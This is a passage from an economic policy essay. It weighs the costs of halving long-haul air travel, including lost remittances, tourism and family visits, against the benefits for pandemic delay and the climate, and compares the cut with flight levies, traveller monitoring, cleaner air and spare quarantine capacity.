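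Travel also lets people work abroad and send money home. These remittances came to an estimated $856 billion worldwide in 2024, of which $653 billion went to low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home*. In both 2023 and 2024, developing countries received more from remittances than from foreign direct investment and official aid combined, according to UN DESA's *Monthly Briefing on the World Economic Situation and Prospects* (2025). The poorest countries received $189 billion in remittances in 2024, compared with $66 billion in foreign direct investment, according to the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances*.

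Flying less would put only some of this money at risk. Remittances to low- and middle-income countries fell by only 1.7% in 2020, according to World Bank estimates reported by the Tashkent Times, although air passenger numbers fell by 60%. Migrants already abroad kept earning and sending money. The danger comes from a lasting barrier to migration, which would gradually reduce the number of people working abroad. A tax on holiday flights would do much less harm than tighter visa rules.

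### The losses of 2020 and 2021

Airlines lost $370 billion in 2020 and airports another $115 billion, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Pandemic Forced 60 Percent Drop in Passenger Numbers, ICAO Says*. Losses across the whole economy were much larger, because tourists also pay for hotels, meals and local transport, and those businesses buy from others. UN Geneva (2021) reported an estimate that the collapse of international tourism could cost the world economy $4 trillion by the end of 2021.

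Much of this loss would have happened without travel bans, since many people don't take holidays in a pandemic. The losses were also sudden, whereas under a permanent cut phased in over ten years, hotel staff could find other work and people could spend their money closer to home. The 2020 figures therefore overstate the yearly cost of flying less, but they give a fair idea of what an emergency ban can cost a country that depends on tourists.

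*Understanding the secondary outcomes of international travel measures during the covid-19 pandemic* (Lee, Zhumatova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of the social effects. Families could not reach ageing or dying relatives. Zimbabweans who relied on relatives in South Africa for food and other supplies had less to eat. In a survey of 1,054 people stranded abroad, 64% were in financial distress and 12% had experienced homelessness. But some Norwegians had a better balance between work and home once business trips stopped, and some Australians felt safer.

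These studies are better evidence of what kinds of harm occurred than of how common each kind was. Most used interviews, people with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer surveys, and the restrictions usually coincided with lockdowns. Few looked at restrictions that lasted for years. A modest permanent cut would separate fewer families than a closed border, but its effects would depend on who stopped flying. In Britain in 2020, the loss of flights hurt the poorest 40% about twice as much, in relative terms, as the richest 40%, according to *The behavioural, welfare and environmental impacts of air travel reductions* (Fouquet and O'Garra, 2020). Poorer people fly less often and value each trip more.

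### The climate benefit

Fewer flights would also slow climate change. Aviation emits roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 2.5% of global emissions. If long-haul flights produce half of that, halving them would cut emissions by 250 million tonnes a year. At $200 of climate damage per tonne, that cut would be worth $50 billion a year. Aircraft also warm the climate in other ways, including through the clouds that form behind them, so the full benefit could be at least twice as large.

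Reducing emissions need not cost travellers much if they give up the trips they value least. Fouquet and O'Garra estimated that British aviation emissions would be 41.5% lower in 2020 than without the pandemic, and that this could cost travellers as little as £155 per person. They also modelled a levy that rises with each extra flight a person takes in a year. By 2050 it would cut emissions by 12.7% compared with continued growth. The richest fifth of people would lose 16% of the benefit they get from flying, and the poorest fifth would lose 0.7%.

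A levy like this is a better way to cut flying than a flat limit because it affects few family visits. But it isn't designed to stop infections, and someone on a yearly visit to relatives can carry a virus as easily as someone on their tenth business trip.

### How bans can make a pandemic worse

Governments may hide outbreaks to escape emergency travel bans, a problem that permanent cuts in travel mostly avoid. A country that reports a new disease loses trade and tourism, while other countries get most of the benefit of the warning.

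South Africa faced this problem with Omicron. Its scientists quickly reported the new COVID-19 variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had restricted travel from southern Africa. The bans penalized South Africa for its openness and gave other countries little protection, because the variant was already spreading elsewhere, as the Canadian genomes showed.

A short delay in reporting can cancel much of what a ban achieves. With the influenza in the earlier examples, infections at the source grow about 3.5-fold in a week. If vaccine research starts a week later as a result, the delay cancels more than half of the 13 days gained by a 90% cut in travel. If the ban is only half effective, the world is worse off than with no ban and an immediate report. Nobody can know in advance how long a government would wait, so this is a reason to be cautious about automatic bans, but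 it doesn't prove that they always backfire.

A permanent tax on flights doesn't depend on whether a country reports an outbreak, so it gives governments no reason to hide one. It could make them a little more willing to report, because a country with fewer foreign visitors has less to lose from a travel ban.

Bans can also delay the people and supplies needed to end an outbreak. Much air freight travels in the holds of passenger aircraft, so cancelling passenger flights delays freight too. South African scientists warned in 2021 that the flight bans could leave them short of the chemicals they needed to sequence the virus. COVID-19 restrictions also kept many ships' crew members on board for months after their contracts ended. Lee and colleagues note that seafarers support 80% of international trade. Exemptions for health workers, cargo and crews solve part of this problem, but they don't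 help health workers who need to fly if airlines have stopped flying.

Article 43 of the International Health Regulations is meant to limit these harms. It lets a country go beyond the World Health Organization's advice, on several conditions:

- The measure must not restrict traffic, or intrude on travellers, more than reasonably available alternatives that would give the same protection.
- The country must base it on scientific principles and the available evidence, as well as on any specific guidance from the organization.
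- If the measure significantly interferes with traffic, for example by refusing entry to travellers or delaying them for more than 24 hours, the country must tell the organization within 48 hours and explain its reasons.
- The country must review the measure within three months.

The article therefore permits some travel bans. A government could defend one if quarantine and testing would protect its people less well, or if it had no room to quarantine everyone. The main weakness is enforcement, because the organization can ask a country to reconsider but can't impose a penalty. The dispute over Ebola bans in 2026 also shows how far governments and health agencies can disagree about what the evidence justifies.

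### How much risk would a cut have to remove?

A rough calculation shows how effective a permanent cut would need to be. Clemens and Ginn cite an estimate by Fan, Jamison and Summers (2016) that pandemics cost the world an average of 0.7% of its income a year, counting years with and without one. With world income at about $110 trillion, that is $770 billion a year. If halving long-haul travel costs C a year, it breaks even when it removes this share of expected losses:

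share = C / $770 billion

Choosing C is the hard part. Suppose 500 million of the world's two billion international passengers a year fly long-haul. Halving that number would remove 250 million journeys. If each lost journey costs travellers and their hosts $440 on average, the total is $110 billion, or 0.1% of world income. This figure is deliberately low because it leaves out most of the lost business and research.

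The British estimate of £155 per person gives a higher figure. It was about 0.5% of average income in Britain, and the same share of world income would be $550 billion. However, British people fly more than most, and the British estimate includes short flights.

A very high estimate of the cost comes from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency, which modelled a 75% fall in international tourist arrivals and found a loss of $2.4 trillion. If losses scale proportionally, a 50% cut would cost $1.6 trillion. These figures include tourists who travel short distances and assume a sudden shock.

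The last column of the table uses a higher estimate of pandemic losses. It assumes one pandemic a century as deadly as COVID-19 and values each life at $10 million, as Voth did, which gives an average loss of $2.2 trillion a year.

| Yearly cost of the cut | Share of losses it must remove, at $770 billion a year | Share it must remove, at $2.2 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | 14% | 5% |
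| $550 billion | 71% | 25% |
| $1.6 trillion | More than all of them | 73% |

Halving travel would probably remove much less than 14%. In the earlier example of a country waiting for a vaccine, a four-day delay prevented 4% of deaths if the vaccine arrived on day 100 and almost none if it arrived on day 150. With local measures and a vaccine on day 200, the same delay would prevent roughly 7%. Those cases are well timed, and in many pandemics the vaccine would come too late for four days to matter. The 2009 data can't rule out a larger benefit, but the most favourable end of the range was only 13% fewer deaths.

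The climate benefit changes the result more than any of these figures. If the cut costs $110 billion and prevents $50 billion of climate damage, it has to remove 8% of pandemic losses to break even. If it prevents $100 billion of climate damage, it has to remove just over 1%. At the low cost, flying less might well be worthwhile, but mostly for the climate. At the middle or high cost, neither benefit comes close to covering the cost.

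### Giving extinction more weight

The average of 0.7% may leave out most of the harm from a pandemic that kills nearly everyone. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to disasters that kill at least five billion people. They estimate that a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and they think these measures would lower the chance of such a disaster over that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

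That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. The estimate's weakness is the 0.1-point figure, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but without direct evidence.

The same approach works for travel. Suppose extinction would kill eight billion people and each life is worth $2 million, which is below the American figure because average incomes are lower worldwide. The loss would be $16,000 trillion. A cut in travel that costs $110 billion a year would then break even if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 145,000. The share of the total risk this represents depends on which estimate of the danger from engineered pathogens is right. The last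 column counts extinction as 1,000 times worse, to give weight to the people who would never be born.

| Estimate of the risk | Share the cut must remove, counting people alive today | Share it must remove if extinction is 1,000 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 1 in 30 within a century | 2% | 0.002% |
| Biological risk experts, 1 in 100 by 2100 | 5% | 0.005% |
| Superforecasters, 1 in 10,000 by 2100 | More than all of it | 0.5% |

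With the figures in the last column, almost any reduction in risk would justify halving long-haul travel. But the same figures would rule it out if less travel raised the risk slightly, for example by slowing vaccine research. Nobody knows the effect on risk to within a few thousandths of a per cent, or even whether it would be an increase or a decrease, so giving extinction enormous weight makes the question more important but doesn't settle whether to halve travel.

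Shulman and Thornley raise a different objection, that this kind of reasoning "overshoots". If extinction matters so much more than everything else, governments should impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject a government that tried. They argue that governments should fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that this would reduce the risk almost as much. They also support some projects that mainly help future generations, such as refuges, when people are willing to pay for them.

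Even someone who cares about little except extinction should compare a travel cut with other uses of the money. At $110 billion a year, the cut would cost $1.1 trillion over a decade, nearly three times as much as Shulman and Thornley's measures. To do as much good per dollar as those measures, it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.28 percentage points. Ord's estimate puts the entire risk from engineered pandemics at about 0.34 points per decade, so the cut would have to remove four fifths of it. Even if the other measures worked only a tenth as well as Shulman and Thornley think, the cut would have to remove 8% of that risk to match them, so it would still look like a poor use of money.

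### A levy that pays for protection

Governments could tax flights and spend the money on preventing pandemics. A levy of $10 on each international passenger would raise about $20 billion a year. That is slightly more than the US biodefence budget request that Shulman and Thornley describe, which was for $88.2 billion over five years, or about $18 billion a year. The request included money for better protective equipment and for prototype vaccines against the virus families most likely to cause pandemics.

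Economists usually justify a tax like this by the harm an activity does to other people. If halving long-haul travel removed 1% of the $770 billion in expected losses, each of the 250 million journeys avoided would have caused about $31 of harm on average. In Clemens and Ginn's basic model, the harm is zero, because less travel only delays the disease. The case for the tax therefore depends mainly on how governments spend the revenue. Part of it could compensate countries that report outbreaks early, which would directly reduce the incentive to hide them.

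A small levy on flights would hardly change how many people fly. That helps if the aim is to raise money steadily, but governments might spend the revenue on something other than pandemic protection. A general tax could pay for the same protection, and would be fairer if everyone benefited, including people who never fly.

### Using travellers as an early warning

Laboratories can test volunteers as they leave their flights, or look for viruses in the waste from aircraft toilets. Infections found this way can reveal an outbreak abroad even if the country where it began has not noticed or reported it, so governments gain less by hiding one.

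The value of such monitoring follows from the same mathematics as the delay formula. If it detects a share s of infected passengers, the first detection comes, on average, after about 1/s of them have left the source. Raising s from one value to a higher one brings the warning forward by

days gained = ln(new share / old share) / b

where b is the growth rate. For the influenza in the earlier examples, doubling the share gives 3.9 days of extra warning, and increasing it tenfold gives 13 days. These are exactly the delays that come from cutting travel by 50% and 90%.

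In the earlier example, about 190 people have caught the disease by the time the first infected passenger leaves the city. Monitoring would first find the disease after roughly 19,000 infections if it detects 1% of infected passengers, or after about 1,900 if it detects 10%. Laboratory work would use up some of the time gained, and a test for known viruses could miss a new one.

An extra day of warning helps only if people act on it, whereas a cut in travel delays the disease whether or not anyone responds. But warning helps every country, including the one where the outbreak began, and travellers lose almost nothing. Waste from long flights is particularly useful to test because more passengers use the toilet. If half of all long flights were cut and laboratories kept sampling the same share of the rest, the warning would come 3.9 days later.

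Monitoring can extend beyond airports. Shulman and Thornley recommend a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would look for unusual changes in genetic material from rivers and sewage. Its operators would not need to know in advance which pathogen to look for. Covering the United States would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, about a tenth of the low estimate for halving long-haul travel. The network would be most valuable against a disease that spreads for a long time before people fall ill, because it could then give months of warning instead of days.

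### Cleaner air and spare quarantine rooms

Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can remove viruses from indoor air. *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks*, a report by the research group Rethink Priorities and the campaign group 1Day Sooner, proposes extending existing air quality standards to cover airborne pathogens. Clean air works before anyone has detected an outbreak, as a permanent cut in travel does, but it also lowers the reproduction number, which a cut in travel does not.

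Suppose cleaner air prevented one in ten of the infections that each case would otherwise cause. For an influenza with an R0 of 1.5, this would lower the reproduction number to 1.35 and the share of the population infected from 58% to 47%. That is about a fifth fewer infections, more than the 14% reduction that a $110 billion programme needs to break even. For a disease with an R0 of 3, the same improvement would lower the share infected only from 94% to 92%, so the improvement would need to be much larger or be combined with other measures. Cleaner air would do little against diseases such as Ebola that spread mainly by direct contact.

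Cleaner air in offices and schools might not prevent a tenth of all infections, because many happen at home. But the equipment would also reduce colds and seasonal influenza, so buying it would bring some benefit even if no pandemic came.

Spare quarantine capacity is useful for a narrower purpose, keeping a disease out of a country altogether. About 5.5 million people a day travel internationally by air. Holding them all for 14 days would take 77 million rooms, which is impossible. If travel fell by 99%, 770,000 rooms would be enough, or about 470,000 for an influenza that needs only 8.6 days of quarantine. A country could contract with hotels and camps and train staff in advance, then let people fly normally until an outbreak began. It would still have to act before infected travellers began spreading the disease locally, so the rooms would be far more useful to a country that also had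 good early warning.
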